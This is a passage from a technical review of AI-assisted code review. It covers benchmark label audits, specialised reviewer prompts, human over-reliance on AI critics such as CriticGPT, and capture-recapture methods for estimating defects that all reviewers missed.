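| Farrag | Audited with stronger tests, Java added | 10.6% | 16.0% | 5.4 points |
| Farrag | Also checked against the requirements | 3.7% | 5.9% | 2.2 points |

Farrag found that the files originally released for MBPP, a collection of simple Python tasks, defined the tests but never ran them. Every program that loaded therefore counted as passing, including 252 buggy ones. When Farrag ran the tests, all the buggy programs failed, but so did 26 of the 533 programs labelled correct.

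The 533 MBPP pairs also came from only 91 different tasks, so each correct program appeared about six times on average, and one wrong label could count against a reviewer several times. Eight programs labelled correct were actually faulty, and they made up 46 of the 533 correct entries. More than half of the distinct buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of indentation errors, which the prompts told reviewers to ignore.

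Stronger tests missed some wrong labels. Farrag checked programs, mainly ones that reviewers had rejected, against their written requirements and found defects in 79 that were labeled correct and had passed the audit. One task was to find the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by a given number. For an input of 7, the program labeled correct returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. A reviewer that rejected this program was right, but under the original labels the rejection counted as a mistake.

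Farrag concentrated on rejected programs, so a defective program that every reviewer accepted would probably still be labelled correct. The rates in the last row may therefore be slightly too low.

The bad labels explain only part of the difference between the two experiments. Even with the original programs and scoring, the newer models' rejection rate rose by only 5.4 points, compared with 18.8 in the original experiment. The models, their settings and some of the surrounding instructions had all changed, so it's unclear which of these explains the rest of the difference.

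On the original programs, the fullest prompt multiplied rejections of correct code by a similar factor in both experiments, 1.45 in the first and 1.37 in the second. The newer models rejected far fewer correct programs to begin with, so a similar proportional increase produced fewer extra false alarms. In a separate comparison, rejections of correct code rose by 1.9 points for Claude Opus 5.5 and 7.8 points for the smaller Haiku 5.5. The bias that Jin and Chen reported therefore seems to be real, but it may cause few extra false alarms with a strong current model.

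### What an explanation is worth

The fullest prompt hardly improved recall, because the newer models already caught 99% of the buggy programs when asked only for a verdict. Its benefit was that developers also received an explanation and a proposed fix with a rejection. When the models correctly rejected a buggy program, 99.5% of their explanations identified the planted defect, according to AI judges. Their fixes passed the available tests 93.1% of the time, or 85.1% on the two strongest sets of tests.

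Farrag estimates that for 100 programs, ten of them buggy, asking for explanations and fixes would add about two false alarms and provide about nine working repairs. If a false alarm wastes ten minutes, the request saves time overall as long as each working repair saves more than about two minutes. With the audited labels, it would add about five false alarms instead of two. These programs are also very short, and explaining a defect that involves several files is probably much harder.

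A developer should test a proposed fix before accepting it. When models wrongly rejected programs that had passed all of Farrag's checks, 28.9% of the fixes they proposed failed the tests or did not run.

When an AI reviewer rejects a program and proposes a fix, Jin and Chen's filter uses the fix to check the rejection. It runs the original program and the fix on the same tests and on newly generated inputs. It cancels the rejection if the two programs behave identically, or if the fix fails where the original works. In Farrag's replication, the filter cancelled 62 of 195 rejections of Python programs labelled correct. This reduced the false-positive rate from 12.5% to 8.6%, but the share of buggy programs accepted rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The filter only works on code that can be run, so it would not help with a research summary or most factual answers.

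### Do specialised reviewers find more?

Many AI review systems give each reviewer a narrow task. As with the panels that reviewed research papers, a fair test would compare these specialists with the same number of identical general reviewers, because repeated reading can find more defects even without specialization.

*iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a security reviewer developed at Huawei and two universities. Senior developers wrote 38 procedures, each for one type of weakness. A conventional program first examines the code and selects the procedures that could apply, so the reviewer doesn't look for memory leaks, for example, in code that never allocates memory.

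To find a memory leak, the model first works out what the relevant functions do. It then lists the paths the program can take from where it reserves memory to the end of the function, and checks whether any of them fails to release the memory. This resembles the procedures given to human testers and code analysts at Bosch.

Peng and colleagues tested the system on 345 programs with known security defects and 337 without. The table shows results with the model Qwen 2.5, averaged across defect types, with more common types given more weight.

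| Instructions | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report any security weakness | 73.6% | 41.3% | 45.6% |
| Check for a list of weakness types | 62.5% | 30.8% | 39.0% |
| One simple question for each relevant type | 75.3% | 43.3% | 47.2% |
| One detailed procedure for each relevant type | 75.5% | 62.7% | 64.0% |

Dividing the work into simple questions raised recall by only two points over the general prompt. Replacing those questions with detailed procedures raised it by another 19 points. The benefit seems to come mainly from telling the model how to check for a defect rather than from giving it only one type to look for. Human inspection experiments similarly gave better evidence for assigning readers active tasks than for dividing the tasks among them.

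Peng and colleagues did not compare their system with repeated general readings, so some of the improvement may come from asking the model more questions. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because asking a separate simple question about each relevant type barely helped. But a detailed procedure can contain several questions, and several complete readings with the general prompt might have found more than either the simple questions or the detailed procedures.

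The list of weakness types, which is close to a human reviewer's checklist, lowered precision and recall. It also lowered the F1 score of a second model, a version of DeepSeek R1, from 48.4% to 45.3%. A long list may suggest defects that the code could not contain. In one example, Qwen, when given the list, reported that an attacker could inject operating-system commands into a function that never called the operating system.

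Still, engineers judged that 33% of Qwen's comments described the known defect accurately when the model had the list, compared with 22% without it. The list may have helped Qwen describe defects, even though Qwen found fewer of them with it. The list contained only names, so a checklist that explained how to recognise each defect might work better.

Alibaba's OpenCodeReview chooses a checklist for each file to avoid irrelevant criteria. Li and colleagues wrote rules for common programming languages and configuration formats, which a project can replace or extend. A reviewer might check one file for errors between parallel tasks and another for exposed passwords. The same pull request always gets the same checklists. Li and colleagues tested only the complete system and didn't compare these checklists with general instructions or with the same number of identical reviewers.

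*DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes a code review system at the Indian healthcare company Tata 1mg that uses six AI reviewers, one each for security, documentation, performance, maintainability, errors and business requirements. Each receives the information relevant to its role, and only the business reviewer sees the description of what the change should achieve. Khare and colleagues argue that a model can examine code more thoroughly when it concentrates on one aspect. In their experiment with more than 200 engineers, the system reduced review time, but that does not show how many defects the reviewers found or whether six general reviewers would have done as well.

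### Perspectives for models

A checklist written for human reviewers may not give a model enough detail. Fukuda, Nakagawa and colleagues (2025) argue this about design documents at Fujitsu in *Development of Automated Software Design Document Review Methods Using Large Language Models*. An experienced engineer who reads the checklist question "Are there any redundant classes?" knows how to recognise one, but they think a general-purpose model needs to be told which parts of the document to examine and what makes a class redundant. They therefore divided review into 11 "perspectives", including consistency, ambiguity and feasibility. One instruction for ambiguity is to list every double negative.

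These are types of check, not the viewpoints of different users as in perspective-based reading. In their experiments, Fukuda and colleagues also tested converting spreadsheet tables into a format that made the headings clear to the model. This improved defect detection, but the experiments did not compare 11 specialised checks with 11 general readings.

Comparing perspectives with checklists is a standard experiment for human reviewers, and *On the Impact of the Model-based Representation of Inconsistencies to Manual Reviews* (2017) lists several examples. The AI studies described above do not make this comparison. Peng and colleagues come closest by comparing detailed procedures with a list, but their procedures targeted types of defect rather than the needs of a tester, designer or user.

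A direct test could have one model review the same programs, which contain known defects, under four conditions with the same number of readings in each. In the first, the reviewers would get general instructions, and in the second, they would all get the same good checklist. In the third, each would do a different user's task, such as writing tests or building a design. In the fourth, they would all write tests. Comparing the last two conditions would show whether different perspectives help or whether one demanding task works just as well. Researchers would need to count false alarms in every condition and keep total computation similar, because writing tests takes more work than answering a checklist.

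### Does a persona help?

A perspective gives the reader both a role and a task. Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026), in *Agents with Feelings?*, tested something closer to a role alone by giving AI reviewers different personalities and emotions. Each review team had two writers and a supervisor who combined their comments. The researchers described each reviewer as high or low in conscientiousness, openness and extraversion, or as neutral, and gave it one of six emotional states, which produced 54 profiles. They tested teams whose members shared one profile and 24 teams with mixed profiles, using four models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.

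This study compared mixed teams with equally large teams of reviewers who shared a profile, which the studies of specialised duties did not do. For three of the four models, the best mixed team scored higher than the best team with a shared profile, but only by 0.02 to 0.19 points on scores of about 7 out of 100. The score, BLEU, measures how much of a comment's wording matches what a human reviewer wrote, so an AI reviewer could find a defect and still score badly for describing it in different words.

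Ding and colleagues also chose the teams in a way that favours the mixed ones. They built the teams from the three profiles that had done best for each model, then selected the best of the 24 combinations on the same 377 code changes. With so many combinations, one can easily come out slightly ahead by chance. Profiles that worked well for one model had almost no tendency to work well for another. For the largest model, none of the 54 profiles beat a baseline profile that the model had chosen as the best description of itself.

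In every team, one writer checked defects, robustness and style while the other checked maintainability, performance and extensibility, so the experiment can't show whether dividing these duties helped. It gives little reason to spend time designing personalities for code reviewers.

Personas can still change how much work a team does. Ding and colleagues also tested programming teams in which one member reviewed the code and could ask for revisions. Highly conscientious teams made revisions on 75% of tasks, compared with 58% for teams low in conscientiousness, but their finished programs were slightly less likely to pass the tests.

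## Do people find more with an AI reviewer beside them?

In most organisations, a person still decides what to do about an AI reviewer's reports. Together, the person and the AI can do better than either would alone, worse than both, or somewhere in between.

Suppose a program has ten defects. An AI reviewer finds five, a person reading alone finds five, and two are on both lists, so the merged list has eight. Now suppose the person starts from the AI's list, keeps its five defects, searches less carefully than usual and finds only one more. The pair finds six. If the person also deletes two of the AI's correct reports, the pair ends up with four, fewer than either would have found alone.

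Over-reliance means accepting an AI reviewer's judgement when it is wrong, for example by approving a faulty program because the AI reported no problems. Under-reliance means rejecting the AI's judgement when it is correct. Anchoring here means concentrating on the places the AI flagged and neglecting the rest.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that teams of people and AI often do worse than the better of the two would alone. Teams were more likely to benefit when the people were better at the task than the AI, or when the AI did only part of it.

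### OpenAI's CriticGPT

CriticGPT was an early attempt to build an AI reviewer specifically to help people. OpenAI pays contractors to rate ChatGPT's answers and trains on the ratings, so a contractor who overlooks a bug may reward faulty code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in ChatGPT's code.

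To create test cases, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. OpenAI also asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug at least once in three attempts, though it did not enforce this strictly. A second test set contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, which contractors had already caught.

The human reviewers came from the same pool of contractors. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. Those working with CriticGPT received a form already filled in with its comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. They often deleted comments but less often added their own.

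CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the inserted bugs than people working alone. McAleese and colleagues tested people paired with CriticGPT on ChatGPT's own mistakes. Other contractors judged the reviews without knowing who had written them. The pairs' reviews were much more thorough than those of people alone and about as thorough as CriticGPT's. They contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's reviews, but more than those of people alone.

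The people in these pairs therefore helped mainly by removing bad reports, as review meetings do. This did not make the judges like the reviews more. They preferred the pairs' reviews to those of a person working alone 60% of the time, compared with 63% for CriticGPT's reviews.

In another test, CriticGPT examined answers that a first contractor had rated as flawless, most of which were not code. When it reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer along with the report. In 24% of these cases, the second contractor agreed that the problem seriously lowered the answer's rating. Without a report, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers that poorly. The difference probably overstates how much CriticGPT helped, because the 24% covers only answers where it reported a problem. Some contractors may also have believed problems that CriticGPT invented.

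AI comments are of little use when the AI cannot find the bug. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. Comments from an early AI critic did not help significantly, and the researchers report that the critic could not spot the bugs in these solutions.

The code in these experiments was usually short, and the inserted bugs differed from the mistakes that models make on their own. In December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues wrote that CriticGPT was built for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". OpenAI's later reviewer can search a whole project and run code. Trębacz and colleagues still call over-reliance a serious risk, because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also report that fewer accepted changes now need later bug fixes, but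 give no figures or comparison group.

### Starting from the AI's list

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether an AI review changes how people search. Its 29 participants, nearly all working developers, produced 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs. The researchers had planted one to seven issues in each program. Most concerned the code's structure or documentation, and about a quarter to a third were functional faults.

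In a third of the reviews, the developer had no help. In another third, the developer started from a review by ChatGPT, running GPT-4. In the rest, the developer started from a review that the researchers had written but presented as an AI's. This review correctly listed every planted issue.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
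| Issues reported per review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, across all reviews | 484 | 371 | 407 |

ChatGPT's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If a developer who finds 50% alone had read independently, and someone had then merged the two lists, the pair could expect to find

1 − (1 − 0.50)(1 − 0.42) = 71%

of the planted issues. The developers who started from ChatGPT's list found only 50%. The comparison is rough, because it combines a median with an average and assumes that people and ChatGPT miss issues independently. Still, merging separate lists would have gained nothing only if ChatGPT had found nothing that the developers missed.

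With only 24 reviews in each condition, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. If unaided developers find an issue half the time, the researchers' statistical model implies that developers with ChatGPT's review would find it between 33% and 66% of the time, which is below 71% even at the top of the range.

Tufano and colleagues attribute the result partly to anchoring. Reviews covered about the same number of lines on average in all three conditions, but developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same places. In one program, three developers working without help reported eight issues in places where only one of them had commented. Three developers who had ChatGPT's review reported three such issues. Anchoring could reduce the benefit of adding a second human reviewer if both start from the same AI review.

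The reviews that started from ChatGPT's list were longer, mostly because of minor issues. Two other developers rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and the additional issues ChatGPT raised an average of 1.6. ChatGPT also missed some serious faults, including a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16.

Even the complete review did not save time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports a similar problem in a randomised trial at Meta in late 2024, in which an AI wrote repairs in response to reviewers' comments. Reviewers who could see the repairs took longer, because they felt responsible for checking them too. The slowdown disappeared when Meta showed the repairs to the code's author and collapsed them for reviewers.

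A current AI reviewer would probably find far more than ChatGPT did in 2024, and a pair that kept the AI's reports would also find more. But the person would still be needed to find the defects the AI misses, and anchoring affects that search. The complete review can't show how large this effect would be with a very good AI reviewer, because it left no planted issues for the developers to find.

### Fact-checking with different kinds of help

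Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the kind of help matters. Participants judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers were accurate. One example, from an answer about green lakes, was "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", referring to phosphorus and nitrogen. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct.

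The AI assistant, a specially trained version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims and searched the web for each one. It selected quotations from the pages it found, explained how they related to each claim, and gave a verdict on every claim and on the whole sentence. It also had a confidence score, based on how often repeated runs reached the same verdict.

The researchers recruited online workers without screening them for fact-checking skill and divided them into ten groups of about 72 people. One group worked without help, eight saw different parts of the assistant's output, and the last saw two outputs that argued for opposite verdicts, as in a short debate. The results below are for the 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident, where its own verdicts were right only 60.5% of the time.

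| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | 68.7% | – | – |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of the above, with reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |
| Two opposing outputs | 64.9% | – | – |

(The 45% is calculated from the other figures.) The other groups, including one that saw the assistant's full output with its confidence score, did slightly better than people without help, but not significantly.

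The full output helped people most when the AI was right and harmed them most when it was wrong. Adding the confidence score did not prevent the harm. People who saw only the verdict and the confidence score also did significantly worse than unaided people when the AI was wrong. People who saw selected quotations did better than unaided people when the AI was right and no worse when it was wrong.

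The best kind of help therefore depends on how often the AI is right. Compared with no help, the full output raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 16 when it was wrong. The quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the AI was right and by 2.5 when it was wrong. If these effects stayed the same, the full output would be better than the quotations only if the AI were right at least three quarters of the time. A team with an assistant that accurate would also have to ask whether the person was improving on the AI at all.

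Across the full set of 1,918 sentences, the AI alone was right about 87.7%, compared with 75.1% for people without help in the first round of experiments. People with AI help did better than people without it, but worse than the AI alone. On the least certain sentences, people with AI help did better than either, so the benefit depends partly on which outputs people receive.

The evidence that people over-rely on the full output is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The harm from the full output when the AI was wrong was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The overall improvement from quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but it was the best of nine comparisons with unaided people, and a standard correction for nine comparisons would make it non-significant. People who saw quotations also did not do significantly better than those who saw the full output without a confidence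 score.

People relied too much on the assistant even though the instructions and a note beside its output warned that it made mistakes. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues offered to double people's hourly pay if they were right at least 80% of the time. People without help then did better on the sentences that the AI got wrong, but those who saw its reasoning and verdicts still relied on it too much. Every kind of help also made people take longer over each sentence.

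In a later round, after many participants had gained practice, quotations no longer made a significant difference. On the same 280 sentences, unaided people were now right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than people with quotations had been earlier. Showing the full output with a confidence score lowered accuracy to 70.0%. Results from testing an AI assistant on new reviewers may therefore no longer hold a few months later.

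These experiments have no exact equivalent for code, but they suggest giving a reviewer something to check instead of a conclusion to accept. An AI reviewer could show an input and the program's output, then let the person decide whether the output is wrong. A person who runs the program on that input can't be misled by a false description of what the program does, though they may still not know what it should do.

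### Do people read AI-written code differently?

A person's attitude to AI may affect how they read code as well as how they treat an AI reviewer's comments. Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. The files were based on code that people wrote before ChatGPT or GitHub Copilot existed. The researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and added an invented prompt to each. Some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw the same passage without it, so any difference came from the label and not from the code.

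Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was negligible for passages that people could read quickly, but reached about 15 seconds, or 60%, for a more complex passage of 25 lines. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length whether or not the code was labelled, which Khojah and colleagues take as a sign that they read it equally thoroughly. Several participants, however, had said they read AI-generated code more carefully.

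The study does not show whether the extra time helped people find defects. The researchers inserted faults in the files, but they did not count how many each participant found, and they told participants that their performance would not be assessed. An earlier eye-tracking study that they cite found that people who looked at buggy code for longer found more bugs. But people may spend longer on labelled code because the label makes ordinary complexity look suspicious. One participant said that odd code from a person probably had a reason behind it, while odd code from an AI immediately seemed strange.

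Fourteen of the 32 participants used the prompt in their review. Some treated it as documentation, and others as a requirement that the code had to meet. Keeping the prompt with the code could therefore give reviewers part of the specification they often lack, with almost no extra work.

Suspicion can also lead people to reject good work. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between two repairs for each of four security flaws. AI models had written all the repairs, and all had passed the relevant tests. After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two repairs and let them choose again. Some switched to the repair they now believed a person had written, and a few gave that as their reason. Most participants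 did not mention authorship when they explained their final choice.

Records of everyday code review also suggest that people treat AI-written code and comments differently from human-written ones. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. Projects adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested and 56.5% of those that people suggested. These differences could come from distrust of AI or from the quality of its work, since AI-generated code may need more discussion and many of the rejected suggestions may have been poor.

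People distrust AI-written code but rely too much on AI reviewers. The two can easily occur together because a comment on a particular line is easy to check, while nothing in a review points to a defect that the AI missed. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, about half of the developers reported worrying that they had not read a change closely enough after relying on an AI review.

### Should the person read first?

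Tufano and colleagues suggest holding back the AI review until the person has submitted their own. The AI's list then wouldn't anchor the person's first search, but could still add defects the person had missed. Independent preparation before an inspection meeting has the same rationale. Jain and colleagues cite a finding by Buçinca and colleagues that making people decide before they see an AI's advice can reduce over-reliance.

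In Tufano's experiment, starting from an AI review did not save time. If that holds more generally, a team would lose little by having the person read first, although it would still need time to go through the AI's reports. The order matters most where a missed defect would do serious harm and the person is good at finding defects that the AI misses. A reviewer who would otherwise only glance at the code could easily do better by starting from the AI's list of places to check.

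*Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at WirelessCar, a Swedish company, that compared AI reviews shown at the start with an assistant developers could question when they wanted. Developers generally preferred the AI review at the start, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the code change was. The experiment did not measure how many defects they found.

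None of the code-review experiments described here tested whether people find more defects by reading the code before or after they see the AI's findings. In both the CriticGPT experiment and Tufano's, people with AI help saw its comments before writing their own. To compare the two orders, researchers would need to assign developers to them at random, use code with known defects, and give both groups the same total time. They should also have people and AI reviewers work separately, then merge their lists of defects. If people who read first still found fewer defects than the merged lists contained, they would be losing defects while judging the AI's reports, not while searching.

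A person who has just read a passage and found nothing wrong may be reluctant to accept an AI's report of a defect there, much as inspection teams tend to drop defects that only one member noticed. Reading before seeing the AI's reports might therefore reduce over-reliance on the AI but increase under-reliance. It might help to ask people to delete a report only after finding specific evidence against it, as Alibaba's system does with its own reports.

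Another arrangement is to give the AI's findings to the author, who deals with them before a human reviewer sees the code. Newman and colleagues included this practice in their survey. This avoids anchoring the reviewer to particular lines, and authors may find AI criticism easier to take. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), Alami, Cassee and colleagues interviewed 20 engineers, who found AI criticism less emotionally demanding than criticism from colleagues, although long AI reviews took more mental effort to process. But a reviewer who knows that the code has already passed an AI review may assume that little is left to find, and so read it less carefully.

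## How can one estimate what every reviewer missed?

A team deciding whether to add another reviewer or release the work needs some idea of how many defects are left. When two people review the same work separately, the overlap between their lists of defects is a clue to how many both missed.

### Estimating from two readers' overlap

Biologists use this idea to count animals, in a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and release them, then make a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half the fish in the lake.

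In a review, each reader's list is a catch. Suppose the work contains N defects, one reader finds n₁ of them, another finds n₂, and m defects are on both lists. The first reader's recall is n₁/N, but nobody knows N. Among the defects that the second reader found, however, the first reader's recall was m/n₂. If those defects are a fair sample of all the defects, the two shares should be about equal:

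n₁/N ≈ m/n₂, so N ≈ n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

This formula divides by zero when the lists share nothing. In 1951, Chapman published a version that avoids this and corrects for small numbers:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

If one reader finds 12 defects and the other finds 10, with six in common, together they have found 16 different defects. Chapman's formula estimates the total as 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or about 19, so both readers missed about three. The estimate is rough, because chance affects the overlap. Its standard error is about 3, so the true total could easily be anything from 16 to 25.

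Anna and Ben, the two readers in the example at the beginning, found six and four defects, with three in common. Chapman's formula gives a total of about eight defects. They would conclude that one was left, but their program had three more.

The readers must read the same version, with no repairs in between, and must not see each other's findings, but they need not be equally skilled. Someone also has to remove false alarms and recognise when two differently worded reports describe the same defect. The hardest condition to meet is that the defects one reader finds must be no easier for the other reader to find than the defects the first reader missed.

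### Why the estimate can be too low or too high

Suppose a program has 100 defects, and two readers each have a 55% chance of finding each defect in the easy half and a 5% chance of finding each defect in the hard half. Each reader finds about 30 defects, and about 15 are on both lists. The simple formula estimates 59 defects in total. The readers have found 45 between them, so they would expect 14 more, but 55 remain. The overlap was large because both readers mostly found the easy defects, even though neither influenced the other. Shared training or a gap in the specification can also make the estimate too low by causing both readers to miss the same defects.

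Dividing up the work instead makes the estimate too high. Suppose two readers each specialise in a different half of 100 defects, with an 80% chance of finding any defect in their own half and a 12% chance of finding any other. Each would find about 46, but they would share only about ten. The simple formula would then give about 220 defects, more than twice the true number. It is therefore unsuitable for a team that assigns one reviewer to security and another to performance.

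False alarms also push the estimate up, because they usually appear on only one list. If the readers with 12 and 10 defects each add three different false alarms, Chapman's formula gives 31 instead of 19. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, show that when one list is complete and correct, the simple formula overestimates by a factor of exactly 1 ÷ the other list's precision. In their count of where parts of a very large computer-checked proof are used, a text search with 81.8% precision gave an estimate 1.22 times the true number.

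False reports from AI reviewers can seriously inflate an estimate of how many problems every reviewer missed. In the repeated security scans by Tal and colleagues, about half of the reports that did not match the reference list appeared in only one of five runs. If most of those reports are false, an estimate made before checking them will be far too high.

### The record in software inspection

Eick and colleagues first used capture-recapture for software inspection in 1992, applying it to 13 review sessions of requirements and designs. According to Takamatsu and colleagues, nobody knew the true number of defects, so the results could not show whether the estimates were right.

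*Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) tested six estimators in simulations, where the true number of defects is known. It simulated 1,000 inspections of documents with 30 defects for each of 48 combinations of inspector skill and defect difficulty. Chapman's estimator did best overall. It also always gave an estimate, whereas several others often failed to when the inspectors had no defects in common.

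The table shows four of the combinations, all with two highly skilled inspectors. Each inspector had a 72% chance of finding an easy defect and an 8% chance of finding a hard one. The numbers of defects found are averages, and the estimates are medians from Chapman's formula.

| Hard defects, out of 30 | Found by the pair | Estimated total | Estimated left | Actually left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 30 | 2 | 2 |
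| 10 | 20 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
| 20 | 12 | 14 | 2 | 18 |
| All 30 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 25 |

The estimated number left hardly changed, although the true number rose from two to 25. A low estimate can therefore mean that the inspectors found almost everything or that they found only what was easy to find.

El-Emam and Laitenberger argue that an inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. If a team reinspects only when it has found less than 57% of the defects, it only needs to know whether it is below that threshold. They found that using Chapman's estimate for this decision was generally better than never reinspecting. Never reinspecting is a low standard for comparison but a realistic one, because over half of the respondents in a Hewlett-Packard survey they cite had never reinspected anything. But when 20 of 30 defects were hard to find, the inspectors would usually think they had found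 nearly 90% and pass the document, when they had found 41%.

More readers help. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, tested the estimators on real inspections of requirements documents whose defects were known. The estimators generally gave numbers that were too low, and with fewer than four inspectors none was accurate enough. Briand and colleagues recommend the jackknife estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. In its simplest form, it is

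defects found + defects found by only one reader × (k − 1) ÷ k

where k is the number of readers. If four readers find 20 different defects, and only one reader found each of eight of them, the estimate is 20 + 8 × 3/4 = 26. Briand and colleagues also tried correcting the estimators by their average error in earlier inspections, but found that this did not work reliably.

At Lucent, Porter and colleagues rejected capture-recapture because it makes strong statistical assumptions and their inspectors' lists often had no defects in common. When two lists share no defects, Chapman's formula uses only their lengths, so two readers who each found three different defects would get an estimate of 15 for any code. The researchers thought that following the code through testing and use would be most accurate, but the results would come long after the project ended.

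In 2004, Petersson and colleagues reviewed ten years of research on capture-recapture in inspections. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, cites both their review and the original work by Eick and colleagues for the conclusion that the method fails when reviewers' findings depend on one another.

### What correlated models do to the estimate

AI reviewers often miss the same defects. If two reviewers each have recall p, and their misses have correlation r, the simple formula gives about this share of the true number:

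p ÷ (p + r(1 − p))

The nine AI judges that Kohli tested on sentence pairs had an average correlation of 0.391. If two code reviewers had the same correlation, their estimate of the total number of defects would be about half the true number if each found 30% of the defects, and 96% of it if each found 90%. The estimate is least accurate when reviewers miss most of the defects, which is when a team most needs to know that many remain.

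The simple formula can be tested on data from Song, where Claude and GPT-5.4 together found 85 of 150 planted errors, and both models found 35 of those. No matter how the other 50 were divided between the two models, the formula estimates a total of at most about 103 errors, so a team using it would expect 18 or fewer to remain. There were actually 65. These models came from different companies, and two readings by one model could easily give a worse estimate.

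If two readings find exactly the same defects, the formula estimates that none are left. Some repeated AI reviews come close to this. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had three commercial models each judge hardware designs five times, with some randomness in their answers, and all five verdicts were the same for 93–94% of the designs. Such agreement shows that a reviewer is consistent, but under the formula it counts as evidence that no defects are left.

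People's lists may overlap less than models' lists. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports that models tended to name the same limitations of cancer studies, while each expert generally named different ones. An estimate based on overlap would therefore suggest that the models missed fewer limitations than the experts, even if both missed the same number.

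### Adding a different kind of evidence

Researchers have begun to apply capture-recapture to AI reviewers. Theodoro describes two attempts from 2026. Hirashima's VSAT estimates how complete an AI security audit of a web application is. The audit examines the application from several angles, and VSAT treats each angle as a separate catch. Both kinds of bias could be present, because different angles reduce the overlap while a shared model increases it. The two biases may not cancel out.

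Kansal used AI judges to estimate how many labels in a dataset were wrong. The margins of error were valid, but so wide that the estimate was no more useful than a count of the errors the judges had found.

Theodoro studied a different problem, how to count AI agents' actions that no log had recorded. In the main experiment, Theodoro replayed recorded agent sessions on a test system while repeatedly interrupting the system's two activity logs. Theodoro treated the two logs as one list and the system's final state, a third source of evidence, as the other.

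The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. When Theodoro used only the overlap between the two logs, the interval contained the true number in 10 runs. The same interruptions had affected both logs, so their overlap was little help in estimating how many actions were missing from both. Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs for technical faults. If those were counted as failures, it would be unclear whether the method met its 90% target.

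From this and four earlier studies, Theodoro derived six conditions for relying on such an estimate:

- No complete count is available, since one would make the estimate unnecessary.
- Records of the same action can be matched exactly.
- At least two logs list every action separately, whichever route it took, and no log loses a whole batch at once.
- One source is of a different kind from the others.
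- Actions missing from all the logs are as visible to that source as the rest.
- The margin of error allows for losses that come in blocks.

The estimate itself does not show when a condition fails. In one simulation, Theodoro made the logs lose a fifth more of the actions that the final state could not show. The interval then contained the true number in only 19% of trials but was barely wider than before.

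Theodoro tested logs, but the main idea could also work for a review. A team could pool its AI reviewers' findings into one list and compare it with a second list, made up of a person's findings or failures found by testing. Suppose two AI reviewers find 15 and 14 defects, with 11 in common. Together they have found 18, and Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 19. A person then reads the work alone and finds eight defects, two of them new. That brings the known total to 20, which is more than the estimate. Applying the formula to the pooled AI list and the person's list gives a new estimate of about 23, so about three defects remain.

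The estimate depends on the person reading before they see the AI reviewers' findings. If they start from the AI's list and keep most of it, the two sets of findings will overlap almost completely, and the estimate will be close to the number already found. Even a person who reads independently may miss some of the same hard defects as the models, so the estimate of 23 is more likely to be too low than too high.

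### Planting known defects

A team can also use capture-recapture by planting defects, which serve as the marked sample, and counting how many its reviewers catch. If the reviewers catch eight of ten planted defects and find 12 natural ones, their recall appears to be 80%. This suggests that the work had about 15 natural defects and that about three remain.

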